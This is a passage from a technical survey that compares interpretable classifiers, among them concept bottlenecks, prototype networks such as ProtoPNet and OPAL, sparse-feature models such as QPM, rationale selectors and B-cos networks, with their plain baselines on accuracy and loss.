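But the switches may also carry class information. They depend on all of the image's features, and they are trained to improve the class prediction. A network could switch on "red bill" for one species and "striped tail" for another, whether or not the birds have them, and the final layer could identify the species from the pattern of switches. This would explain how a model with such poor CLIP scores gets three quarters of the birds right.

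Panousis and Marcos also tested a post-hoc and a label-free bottleneck with the 312 attributes as concepts. The post-hoc model had 55.5% accuracy and 0.109 precision, and the label-free model had 70.1% and 0.169. A classifier that keeps almost every attribute has a precision of 0.106, because about a tenth of the attributes are present in a typical photograph. The concepts in the post-hoc model's explanations were therefore correct hardly more often than a random selection. Panousis and Marcos note that both designs were meant for much larger concept sets, so they may do better in their usual setting.

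Panousis and Marcos propose comparing such models with a measure called Clarity, the harmonic mean of accuracy, precision and the share of concepts that stay switched off. Clarity is therefore low if any of the three is low. The two models with learned switches differ by only 1.1 points in accuracy, but Clarity is 0.72 for the one with trained scores and 0.38 for the one with CLIP scores.

Fifty people then saw the concepts behind a series of predictions and rated how likely each prediction was to be right, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating was 0.79 for models with trained scores and −0.03 for models with CLIP scores. Across the eight models in the study, these ratings correlated strongly with Clarity (0.97) and with precision alone (0.94). Their correlation with the models' actual accuracy was −0.47, which is not statistically significant with only eight models.

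## Prototype classifiers and classifiers with few features

A prototype classifier explains a prediction by showing examples, whereas a concept bottleneck uses words, which may not fit the image. It might show a patch of the new photograph next to a sparrow's head from the training set, with a score for how similar they are. Many prototype classifiers build on ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others introduced in 2019.

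### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

ProtoPNet's backbone turns a photograph into a grid, for example 7 by 7, with a list of features for each of the 49 patches. The network also learns a fixed number of prototypes for each class. In the simplest case, a prototype is a list of numbers as long as the features of one patch, so the network can compute the squared distance d² between the prototype and every patch. It converts each distance into a similarity,

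ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 patches. A linear layer then multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up for each class. A typical starting weight is 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class.

The training loss is L_pred + λ1·D_own − λ2·D_other. D_own, the clustering loss, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's class, averaged over images. D_other is the same average for prototypes of the other classes. The D_other term is the separation loss, and its minus sign rewards larger distances.

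A learned prototype is a list of numbers that a user can't view as an image. ProtoPNet therefore periodically replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from the training images of its class. After this step, called projection, every prototype corresponds to a patch that a user can see. ProtoPNet then retrains the final layer.

### Where ProtoPNet can lose accuracy

Keeping only the best match for each prototype discards information about how often a pattern appears and where the matching parts lie relative to each other. The number of prototypes also affects accuracy. For example, if the males and females of a species look different, a single head prototype may match only one sex.

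The separation loss can conflict with the classification loss when classes share parts. If two sparrow species have the same brown wing, the wing of one should match the other's wing prototype, but the separation loss penalizes that match. The network must then distinguish the species by a subtle difference between the wings or by other parts.

Projection changes the class scores. Suppose a prototype has a squared distance of 0.1 from a patch in a test image, which gives a similarity of 2.4. If projection moves the prototype to a squared distance of 0.5, the similarity falls to 1.1. With a weight of 1, the class score drops by 1.3, which changes the prediction if that class was leading by less than 1.3.

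Li and King (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search for Explainable Networks*, restate a guarantee from the original ProtoPNet paper. If projection moves the prototypes only a short way, it lowers the correct class's score, or raises another class's score, by at most

m′ · ln((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

where m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. The prediction stays the same if the top score leads by at least twice this amount. But the logarithm is never below ln 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead has to be at least 13.9. The top class would have to be about a million times as probable as the runner-up. Few hard images will meet that condition, so a builder should measure accuracy before and after projection rather than rely on the guarantee.

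### The measured gap

Li and King trained ProtoPNet on three backbones and compared it with the plain backbones on Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of 196 car models. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points.

| Backbone | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.57 | 0.68 | −2.89 | −0.20 |
| ResNet-101 | −0.13 | 5.54 | 4.18 | 3.36 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 2.15 | 12.28 | 4.07 | 4.15 |

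VGG-19 is the least accurate plain backbone on all four datasets, and adding prototypes doesn't lower its accuracy on average. EfficientNet-B6 is the most accurate, and it loses 5.7 points on average. A claim that prototypes don't reduce accuracy may therefore be true for an old backbone but not for the one a builder would use today.

Li and King attribute the gap to backbones that were not designed for prototypes. They use an automated search to find a new backbone for their model, NASXNet, and project each prototype onto the nearest patch from any class, so the prototypes move less. NASXNet comes within 0.9 points of the plain EfficientNet-B6 on CIFAR-10 and CUB and within 1.9 on Stanford Cars. They call this on par with non-explainable models, but on CIFAR-100 NASXNet reaches 75.1% and EfficientNet-B6 reaches 87.2%. Their main comparison also doesn't include the searched backbone with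 an ordinary final layer, so it doesn't show how much the prototypes reduce NASXNet's accuracy.

### ProtoTree, PIP-Net and ProtoPNeXt

ProtoTree (2021) arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point checks the image for one prototype and sends it down one of two branches, so the explanation is a series of yes/no answers. ProtoTree needs no clustering or separation loss, which removes one source of conflict with accuracy. But a wrong answer near the root can send the image to a part of the tree where the correct class is rare.

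PIP-Net (2023) first learns its prototypes without class labels, by training the network to assign the same prototype to matching patches in two altered copies of an image. It then learns a sparse final layer over these prototypes. Matching the patches should make prototypes more consistent from image to image, but the method requires two training stages and two extra loss terms.

*OPAL* compares these designs with a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network. Pets covers 37 cat and dog breeds, Dogs covers 120 dog breeds, and Flowers has 102 categories. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

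| Model | CUB | Stanford Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 86.6 | 75.0 | 58.9 | 17.5 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

Some of the figures for older designs come from their original papers, which may have used different backbones, so the differences between rows don't measure the effect of the design alone. ProtoTree's 17.5% on Flowers is so low that training probably failed. PIP-Net has no gap on the first three datasets but loses 4.5 points on Dogs and 3.8 on Flowers.

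Even PIP-Net's good results depend on the comparison. *QPM* reports a rerun of PIP-Net on ResNet-50 that reached 82.0% on CUB and 86.5% on Stanford Cars, 4.6 and 5.6 points below the plain ResNet-50. Its rerun of ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, reached 79.4% on CUB, while OPAL's table lists ProtoPool at 85.5%. *QPM* could not reproduce ProtoPool's published results even with a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, which ProtoPool's designers had also used.

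In Willard and colleagues' tuning study, which used the ProtoPNeXt framework, cosine similarity and better tuning made ProtoPNet as accurate as its successors. Squared distance depends on both the length and direction of a feature vector, so a faint patch and a vivid patch of the same part can be far apart. Cosine similarity ignores length, which may be why it improved results immediately. Part of the gap in older comparisons, including Li and King's, may reflect the distance measure and training settings rather than the use of prototypes.

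### OPAL's fixed prototypes

In ProtoPNet, the features and the prototypes both change during training, so each has to keep adapting to the other. OPAL avoids this by fixing the prototypes before training starts. For 200 bird species with five prototypes each, a small layer turns the backbone's features into 1,000 scores for each patch, one per prototype. A softmax makes the 1,000 scores at each patch add up to 1, so a higher score for one prototype leaves less for the others. OPAL keeps each prototype's highest score over all patches and scales the resulting vector z to length 1.

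The fixed prototypes are the axes of this 1,000-dimensional space, which are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each class has an anchor a_c with the value 1/√5 on its own five axes and zero on the rest. The class score is −‖z − a_c‖. Since both vectors have length 1,

‖z − a_c‖² = 2 − 2·(z · a_c),

so the predicted class is simply the one whose five values in z have the largest sum. The explanation consists of the five patches where those values arose.

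An OPAL prototype is therefore a detector for one class rather than a pattern taken from a training image, so OPAL needs no projection step and loses no accuracy to one. It trains in a single stage with cross-entropy as the only loss.

The cross-entropy can't approach zero, as it can in an ordinary network, because the distances can only lie between 0 and √2. With 200 classes, even a perfect match gives the correct class a probability of just 1/(1 + 199·e^(−√2)), or 2%. By the published formula, the loss on CUB therefore can't fall below 3.9 nats. Accuracy doesn't suffer, because the order of the classes stays the same, but anyone who needs usable probabilities would have to rescale the scores.

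*OPAL* reports results for nine backbones on five datasets. OPAL matched or beat the plain backbone in 39 of the 45 comparisons. The gains varied widely around an average of 2.94 points, and the largest loss was 1.0 point.

| Dataset | Average gain (points) | Worst backbone | Best backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 4.5 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 7.6 | 2.4 | 12.4 |
| Pets | 1.1 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
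| Dogs | 1.1 | −0.5 | 2.4 |
| Flowers | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.7 |

Birds and cars account for more than four fifths of the total gain. Without them, the average gain is 0.9 points. On ImageNet, OPAL with ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 76.1%, 0.6 points below the plain network.

### The strength of OPAL's baselines

The plain networks and the OPAL versions had the same training, 30 passes through the data at a fixed learning rate of 0.0001. These settings may not suit both equally well, and the paper reports no separate tuning of the baselines.

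Results from other papers suggest that the baselines were weak on exactly the two datasets with the largest gains.

| Network | CUB (%) | Stanford Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 in *OPAL* | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| ResNet-50 with OPAL | 80.8 | 84.3 |
| Plain ResNet-50 in *QPM* | 86.6 | 92.1 |
| Plain ResNet-101 in *OPAL* | 74.9 | 73.8 |
| ResNet-101 with OPAL | 81.4 | 83.9 |
| Plain ResNet-101 in Li and King | 81.5 | 90.2 |

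The ResNet-50 in *QPM* beats the OPAL version by 5.8 points on CUB and 7.8 on Stanford Cars. The comparison isn't exact, because the *QPM* model trained for 150 passes instead of 30 and used a finer feature grid. OPAL might also improve with longer training, but we can't infer from these figures that it would keep its lead.

Another warning sign in *OPAL* is that the accuracy of its plain ConvNeXt baselines on Stanford Cars falls as the networks get larger, from 87.8% for Tiny to 83.9% for Small and 82.1% for Base. The OPAL versions improve slightly with size, from 90.3% to 91.4%. The shared settings evidently suited the larger plain networks badly.

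The rule for choosing the final weights may also favour OPAL. For both networks, the researchers kept the version with the lowest cross-entropy on validation images. An ordinary network can become overconfident, which raises its cross-entropy while its accuracy is still improving, so this rule may pick too early a version. OPAL avoids this problem because its probabilities are capped.

An ablation with ConvNeXt-Tiny also suggests that most of OPAL's gain doesn't come from the parts that produce explanations. The plain network averaged 88.8% over the five datasets, and full OPAL averaged 90.3%. A version with the fixed anchors, but without competition between prototypes and with average scores instead of the highest ones, reached 90.1%. That version can't trace a prototype's score to a single patch, and the parts of OPAL that make this possible add only 0.3 points. The results are therefore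 good evidence that localised explanations need not reduce accuracy much, but weak evidence that they make a well-trained network more accurate.

The number of prototypes has a larger effect. Reducing it from five per class to one lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 81.3% on CUB and from 90.3% to 84.9% on Stanford Cars, but raised it slightly on Pets. Ten per class did no better than five on any dataset, and some of the extra prototypes responded to the background.

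Accuracy alone is a poor guide to these choices. Without the softmax competition, OPAL was 0.3 points more accurate on Dogs, but a class's five prototypes nearly always pointed to the same one or two patches. On CUB, OPAL scored 50.5 out of 100 for how consistently a prototype responds to the same body part, compared with 28.3 for ProtoPNet and 49.8 for PIP-Net.

### Five features per class

A classifier can also keep its explanations short by limiting how many backbone features each class may use. A dense final layer on ResNet-50 gives every class a weight for each of 2,048 features. QPM uses 50 features in total and assigns exactly five of them to each class, whose score is their unweighted sum.

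The method first trains a dense network with an extra loss that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the image. A solver then picks 50 features and assigns five to each class. It maximises the correlation between classes and their features, with a penalty for choosing similar features and a bonus for features that respond to a small area. No two classes may have the same five features, but this constraint is easy to satisfy because 50 features allow more than two million sets of five. The assignment then stays fixed while the backbone trains further, so that the features adapt to the classes that use them.

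Using fewer features than classes forces classes to share features. PIP-Net, by contrast, uses 731 features for the 200 species in CUB, and some of them respond almost entirely to one class. Such a feature explains as little as a concept in the one-concept-per-class interpreters that Parekh and colleagues avoided. In the QPM trained on ImageNet, Rottweiler and Doberman share four features and differ only in one, which is for the head. When a Doberman's head was out of view, the model classified the dog as a Rottweiler, an error that a user could have predicted from the explanation.

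*QPM* gives results for several sparse designs on ResNet-50. SLDD and Q-SENN are earlier models with the same number of features as QPM but a less thorough search for the assignment of features to classes.

| Model | Features per class | CUB (%) | Stanford Cars (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Sparse layer on the dense network's features | 5 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
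| SLDD | 5 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 5 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

QPM is less accurate than the dense network by 1.5 points on CUB, 0.3 on Stanford Cars and 1.9 on ImageNet. The dense baseline is strong, so these small gaps are more convincing than OPAL's gains. The ImageNet gap may be an underestimate, because QPM trained for 40 extra passes there and the dense network did not.

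A sparse layer on the unadapted features loses far more, 18.1 points on ImageNet. Letting the backbone adapt to the sparse layer probably recovers most of this loss, because SLDD also does this and comes within 4 points of the dense network on every dataset. QPM's better assignment adds only 0.6 points to SLDD's result on CUB. Its advantage is larger when the models have fewer features, reaching 1.5 points on CUB with 20 features.

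### Splitting mixed features

Sharing features between classes can make explanations ambiguous. With 50 features and five per class, each feature is used for 20 bird species on average, or 100 classes on ImageNet. Few visual properties are equally important to 100 kinds of object, so a feature often responds to several unrelated things, such as gulls and sparrows. The explanation then shows that the feature was active but not which of those things activated it.

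MonoQPM, by Norrenbrock and colleagues, splits such features after training. For each feature, it takes the correctly classified training images of the classes that use it and records which channels in the earlier layers were active. It compresses each record to a single number and looks for clusters, choosing how many with a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones. Each cluster becomes a separate concept. To test this, the researchers trained QPM on birds and cars together. Many features were used for both, and MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in all of them without having seen the bird-or-car label.

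Splitting doesn't change accuracy. For each feature, MonoQPM finds the highest-scoring class that uses it, keeps only the concepts that belong to that class, and sets the others to the value that means "not present". The top class overall is also the highest-scoring class for each of its own features, so its score stays the same while other scores can only fall. But the model infers the active concept from the class scores instead of detecting it in the image, so if it misclassifies a sparrow as a gull, the explanation will contain gull concepts.

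Building in explanations harms performance in a way that is visible in the loss but mostly not in the accuracy. The accuracies below come from *QPM* and the losses from the MonoQPM experiments, which used the same settings.

| Dataset | Accuracy, dense (%) | Accuracy, QPM and MonoQPM (%) | Loss, dense (nats) | Loss, QPM (nats) | Loss, MonoQPM (nats) | Concepts per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
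| CUB | 86.6 | 85.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 92.1 | 91.8 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.2 | 0.96 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 4.9 |

On Stanford Cars, the sparse model's accuracy is only 0.3 points lower, but its loss is a third higher. On ImageNet, its loss is about 40% higher. Some of the increase may come from poor calibration, which rescaling could correct. Splitting the features doesn't reduce the loss, because it mainly lowers the scores of classes that were already unlikely.

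Those unlikely classes matter more for prediction sets. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured fuzziness, which adds up how plausible the wrong classes remain, so lower is better. They built the sets with two methods. The first adds classes, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold, so small scores on many unlikely classes can make its sets much larger. With this method, splitting reduced fuzziness on CUB from 2.75 to 1.97, slightly below the dense network's 2.05. The second method includes every class whose own probability is high enough. With it, splitting reduced fuzziness only from 1.18 to 1.03, still well above the dense network's 0.65. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's fuzziness was at least three times the dense network's with either method.

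## Input selection, whole-network constraints and written explanations

QPM keeps explanations short by limiting how many features each class may use. A builder can also limit the input. In a select-then-predict model, one network, the selector, picks a few words of a text or regions of an image, and a second network classifies the input from that selection alone, so the selection serves as the explanation. The selection is also a strict bottleneck if the second network really has no access to the rest of the input, so accuracy depends heavily on how much the selector may keep.

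### The objective of a selector

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, designed such a model for text and trained both networks together. The training data contain class labels but no marks showing which words matter. For each text x of L words, the selector gives every word a probability and draws a mask z, with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. Training minimises the expected value, over these draws, of

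L_pred(z) + Ω(z),

where L_pred(z) is the classifier's loss on the kept words and Ω(z) is a penalty on the mask. Without the penalty, the selector could simply keep the whole text.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, used a version of the penalty with a target share d:

Ω(z) = λ1 · max(0, |z|/L − d) + λ2 · Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}| / (L − 1).

Here |z| is the number of kept words. The first term is zero until the selection exceeds the target. The second counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so it favours continuous passages. For example, suppose the target is 20% and the selector keeps four words from the middle of a ten-word sentence. The first term is then 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the four words form two separate pairs, there are four switches and the second term is 4/9 = 0.44. If they form one run, there are two switches and it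 is 2/9 = 0.22.

### Training through a discrete choice

Ordinary training nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, but a mask of zeros and ones doesn't change when a weight moves slightly. Lei and colleagues got around this with REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning. It estimates the gradient for the selector by averaging

loss(z) · ∇ log p(z|x)

over a few sampled masks, where p(z|x) is the probability of drawing mask z. Training thus lowers the probability of a mask in proportion to its loss. The estimate is noisy because it judges the mask as a whole, so a useless word benefits from appearing next to a decisive one. A 17-word sentence has 131,072 possible masks, and a 728-word film review has about 10²¹⁹.

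Another approach replaces the discrete choice with a smooth approximation during training. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes the Gumbel-softmax as the usual practice. In this method, the selector adds random noise to each word's scores and converts them to values close to 0 or 1, which gradients can pass through. HardKuma, by Bastings and colleagues, uses a different distribution for the same purpose.

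Results conflict on whether smooth approximations work better than REINFORCE. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) cites improved performance for HardKuma, but when Jain and colleagues tested a variant of HardKuma against Lei and colleagues' method, the variant did worse on most datasets. The different backbones may explain the conflict. Jain and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained transformer, and note that setting word vectors to zero may disrupt transformer training. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* used an older recurrent network for HardKuma because it did at least as well as BERT.

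Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by training the networks separately. Their method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts. It then scores each word by the attention the word receives in that classifier or by the gradient of the output, and keeps either the top-scoring words or the best continuous passage. A new classifier is then trained on the kept words only. The scores don't have to explain the first classifier faithfully, because the second one makes the prediction from the kept words alone. But FRESH doesn't explain why the first classifier gave those words high scores, and a selector that has read the whole text can encode the label in its choice of words.

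### Accuracy and the share of text kept

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with a classifier that uses the full text. All models used BERT or a close relative. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, and AGNews contains short news items. In Evidence Inference, the task is to predict from the abstract of a medical trial how a treatment affected an outcome. In MultiRC, it is to predict from a passage whether an answer to a question is true. The figures are macro F1 scores (F1 averaged over the classes) in per cent. Each is the mean of five runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

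| Dataset | Share kept | Words kept, about | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 3 | 90 | 81 (80–82) | 74 (47–84) |
| AGNews | 20% | 6 | 94 | 91 (90–91) | 92 (90–92) |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 35 | 73 | 68 (59–73) | 53 (45–56) |
| MultiRC | 20% | 59 | 68 | 67 (66–67) | 64 (61–65) |
| Film reviews | 30% | 218 | 95 | 94 (93–95) | 87 (80–91) |

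The last two columns show the variant of each method that scored best on the test set, so they are slightly optimistic. The gap between FRESH and the full text is nine points on SST and one point on full film reviews. The share of text kept is similar, but 20% of an SST sentence is only three or four words, which may not be enough to include both "not" and the word it negates. A builder therefore has reason to consider the number of words kept as well as the percentage.

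Redundancy in the text also helps. A reviewer who dislikes a film tends to say so repeatedly, so dropping most of the review removes little information about its sentiment. Jain and colleagues found that people shown a random continuous 30% of a film review identified its sentiment 84% of the time, compared with 92% for people shown the passage FRESH had chosen.

The one-point gap on MultiRC is less reassuring. People judged 87% of the answers correctly when they saw only the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence, 69% when they saw FRESH's passages, and 65% when they saw random ones. FRESH's selection loses little compared with the full-text classifier, but that classifier scored only 68, so it probably missed much of the evidence too.

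The range of results on SST suggests that training is a major source of the gap. Lei and colleagues' method averaged 74, but its best run reached 84, higher than any run of the FRESH variant in the table. Evidently, a classifier can do better with three-word selections than it usually does after joint training. Jain and colleagues also report that both end-to-end methods tended to keep either all of the input or none of it, so the researchers cut the selections to the target length at test time. This made the lengths comparable, but the classifiers may have done worse because they had trained on selections of other lengths.

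Requiring a continuous passage made little difference to accuracy. Using attention scores, FRESH reached 81 on SST with either kind of selection. Continuous passages scored two points higher on Evidence Inference and three points lower on AGNews. People found them easier to read, especially on MultiRC, where their average rating was 3.7 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for scattered words.

### Selecting regions of an image

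Hiding pixels from an image classifier can reduce accuracy more severely. L2X, a method from 2018, uses one network to choose a fixed number of patches and another to classify the image with all other patches blacked out. On handwritten 3s and 8s, it reached 95.8% with four patches, against 99.7% without selection. *Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2021) tested L2X on photographs of cats and dogs. Accuracy was 96% with the smooth approximation of selection used in training, but fell to 50%, no better than guessing, with a hard selection of eight patches. A selector's accuracy therefore has to be measured with the hard selection that users will see.

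Bounded logit attention (BLA) selects features instead of pixels. Its backbone produces a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, and an ordinary classifier would average all 49 before predicting the class. BLA gives each position i a score g_i, caps it at zero with ℓ_i = min(g_i, 0), and uses a softmax to turn the capped scores into weights. After training, it keeps the positions where ℓ_i = 0 and averages their features.

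The cap makes the soft weights resemble the hard selection. For example, scores of 2, 0.5 and −30 become 0, 0 and −30. Baumhauer and colleagues multiply these by 0.1 before the softmax, which gives weights of 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The hard selection gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the classifier receives almost the same features as in training. The number of selected positions can also vary, so a large dog can have more than a small one.

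BLA was tested on cats and dogs, 120 dog breeds and the CUB birds, with 20 runs each. The thresholded version of BLA ignores low weights during training. L2X-F is a version of L2X that selects a fixed number of feature positions.

| Model | Accuracy, cats and dogs (%) | Accuracy, dog breeds (%) | Loss, cats and dogs (nats) | Loss, dog breeds (nats) | Loss, birds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
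| Baseline | 99.12 | 83.57 | 0.024 | 0.531 | 1.299 |
| L2X-F | 97.67 | 77.30 | 0.080 | 1.404 | 2.324 |
| BLA | 99.02 | 82.34 | 0.035 | 0.836 | 1.781 |
| BLA with threshold | 99.05 | 82.69 | 0.074 | 1.132 | 2.151 |

On dog breeds, thresholded BLA was 0.9 points less accurate than the baseline, but its loss was more than twice as high. On birds, its accuracy of 68.0% didn't differ significantly from the baseline's, but its loss was two thirds higher. An average over a few positions probably has more extreme values than an average over 49, which would make the classifier overconfident. Baumhauer and colleagues don't report losses after temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the increase reflects lost information.

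Each BLA model started from a finished baseline and trained for up to five more passes, which gives BLA one advantage in the comparison. On ImageNet, thresholded BLA scored 52.5% and the baseline 46.9%. However, these are single runs of two passes each, and the baseline is almost 30 points below the plain ResNet-50 networks in earlier sections.

BLA also hides less of the input than a text selector does. In a deep convolutional network, the features at one position depend on pixels well outside the corresponding square, so a selected position may contain information from regions that the explanation shows as unused. This may partly explain why BLA works on photographs where L2X failed.

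### SelfExplain

A text classifier can also produce explanations without hiding any input. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) adds two explanation layers to pretrained transformers. A parser first divides the sentence into phrases. The local layer scores each phrase by how much the probability of the predicted class changes when the whole sentence is replaced with a representation meant to leave the phrase out. The global layer finds the phrases in the training data whose features are most similar to those of the sentence. For a restaurant review, the explanation might be "the good soup" from the review and "great food" from the training set.

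Each explanation layer also predicts the class, and training minimises

L_Y + α · L_G + β · L_L,

where L_Y, L_G and L_L are the cross-entropy losses of the ordinary output layer, the global layer and the local layer. The ordinary output layer makes the final prediction from the full sentence. The explanation layers can therefore affect accuracy only by changing the shared backbone during training. Even there, conflict is unlikely, because all three losses reward the same class label.

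The results fit this expectation. The table gives percentage accuracy with five retrieved phrases. SST-2 and SST-5 are used to classify the sentiment of a sentence, in two and five grades respectively. TREC-6 and TREC-50 are used to classify questions by type, and SUBJ to classify whether a sentence is subjective.

| Dataset | XLNet | XLNet with SelfExplain | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with SelfExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
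| SST-2 | 93.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| SST-5 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| TREC-6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| TREC-50 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| SUBJ | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 96.3 |

Accuracy rises in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the differences are tiny. TREC-6 has 500 test questions, so XLNet's loss there is one question and RoBERTa's gain is three. Rajagopal and colleagues also tried several values of α and β and reported the best configuration, but left the baselines at their standard settings. The table is good evidence that the explanation layers don't reduce accuracy, but only weak evidence that they raise it.

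The final prediction isn't computed from the explanation, so its accuracy is weak evidence of the explanation's quality. Rajagopal and colleagues tested the explanations separately by training a BERT classifier on them alone, as in FRESH. It reached 84% accuracy with the local phrases, 93% with the retrieved phrases and 90% with the full text. They suggest that the retrieved phrases did better than the full text because they help to disambiguate it. A simpler possibility is that the global layer retrieves phrases that match the classifier's own prediction. The phrases and the prediction agreed completely in a test on SST-2, and the classifier was more accurate than BERT.

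### Scoring patches separately

A builder can constrain every layer of the network instead of adding a selector or an explanation layer. BagNet, an image classifier, computes class scores for each small patch from that patch alone and then averages them, so each patch's contribution is exact. But the average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so BagNet can't use relations between distant parts, such as whether the eyes are above the beak.

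This restriction lowers accuracy considerably. In Fan and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, BagNet reached 63.5% accuracy, 11.8 points below the plain ResNet-50. Training cannot remove the part of this gap that comes from ignoring relations between patches.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks, which *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced, let distant parts of the image interact. They replace the basic operation of a neural network. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the products, which gives wᵀx. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and computes

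ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With B = 1, the unit is linear. With a larger B, it responds strongly only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For an input of length 10, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 9 when B = 1 and 8.1 when B = 2, while a cosine of 0.3 gives 3 and 0.9. The well-aligned input's advantage grows from threefold to ninefold.

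For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, multiply these matrices together, so that the network's output becomes

f(x) = W(x)·x.

The row of W(x) for a class gives the weight of each pixel, and a pixel's contribution is its weight times its value. The contributions add up to the class score because the network has no bias terms, the constants that ordinary layers add to their outputs. In vision transformers, the pixel contributions don't add up exactly to the score, because the codes that mark each patch's position also contribute.

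For each input, many ordinary networks also reduce to a matrix plus a bias, but the matrix usually looks like noise. In a B-cos network, a unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input, and reaches that limit only when the weights align with the input. Training that rewards high scores for the correct class therefore pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. The row of W(x) for "horse", displayed as an image, tends to look like parts of the horse in the photograph.

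Even contributions that add up exactly to the output don't predict how it changes when the input changes. For a single unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. The second input contributes zero because its weight is zero, but removing it raises the cosine to 1 and the output by 1.2, to 3.

Böhle and colleagues varied B on CIFAR-10 while keeping the rest of a small network the same.

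| B | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

This is a fairly clean test of the alignment constraint, because the network with B = 1 has no extra pressure to align. The usual setting of B = 2 lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, and B = 2.5 lowers it by 1.1. As B grew, the explanations looked better and did better in a test of whether they pointed to the right part of the image.

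### ImageNet results and conversion

Training large B-cos networks from scratch takes a lot of compute. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) instead convert pretrained networks. They first rewrite the network without changing its output. B-cos networks represent each colour by its value and its complement so that the explanation can appear in colour. To accommodate this, for example, they give half of the old weight to the value and minus half to the complement, and after the usual normalisation the two parts add up to the original result. They then set B to 2, remove all biases and continue training for up to 90 passes through ImageNet.

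The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The vision transformers (ViT) range in size from tiny (Ti) to large (L), and those marked ViT_c have convolutional first layers. The two standard ResNet-50 networks differ only in their training. The v2 network was trained for longer and on more varied images.

| Network | Standard | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Gap from scratch (points) | Gap after conversion (points) |
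|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 1.1 | −1.7 |
| ResNet-50 v1 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 0.8 | −1.9 |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
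| ViT_c-Ti | 72.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| ViT_c-S | 75.7 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| ViT_c-B | 76.8 | 77.1 | 76.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| ViT_c-L | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

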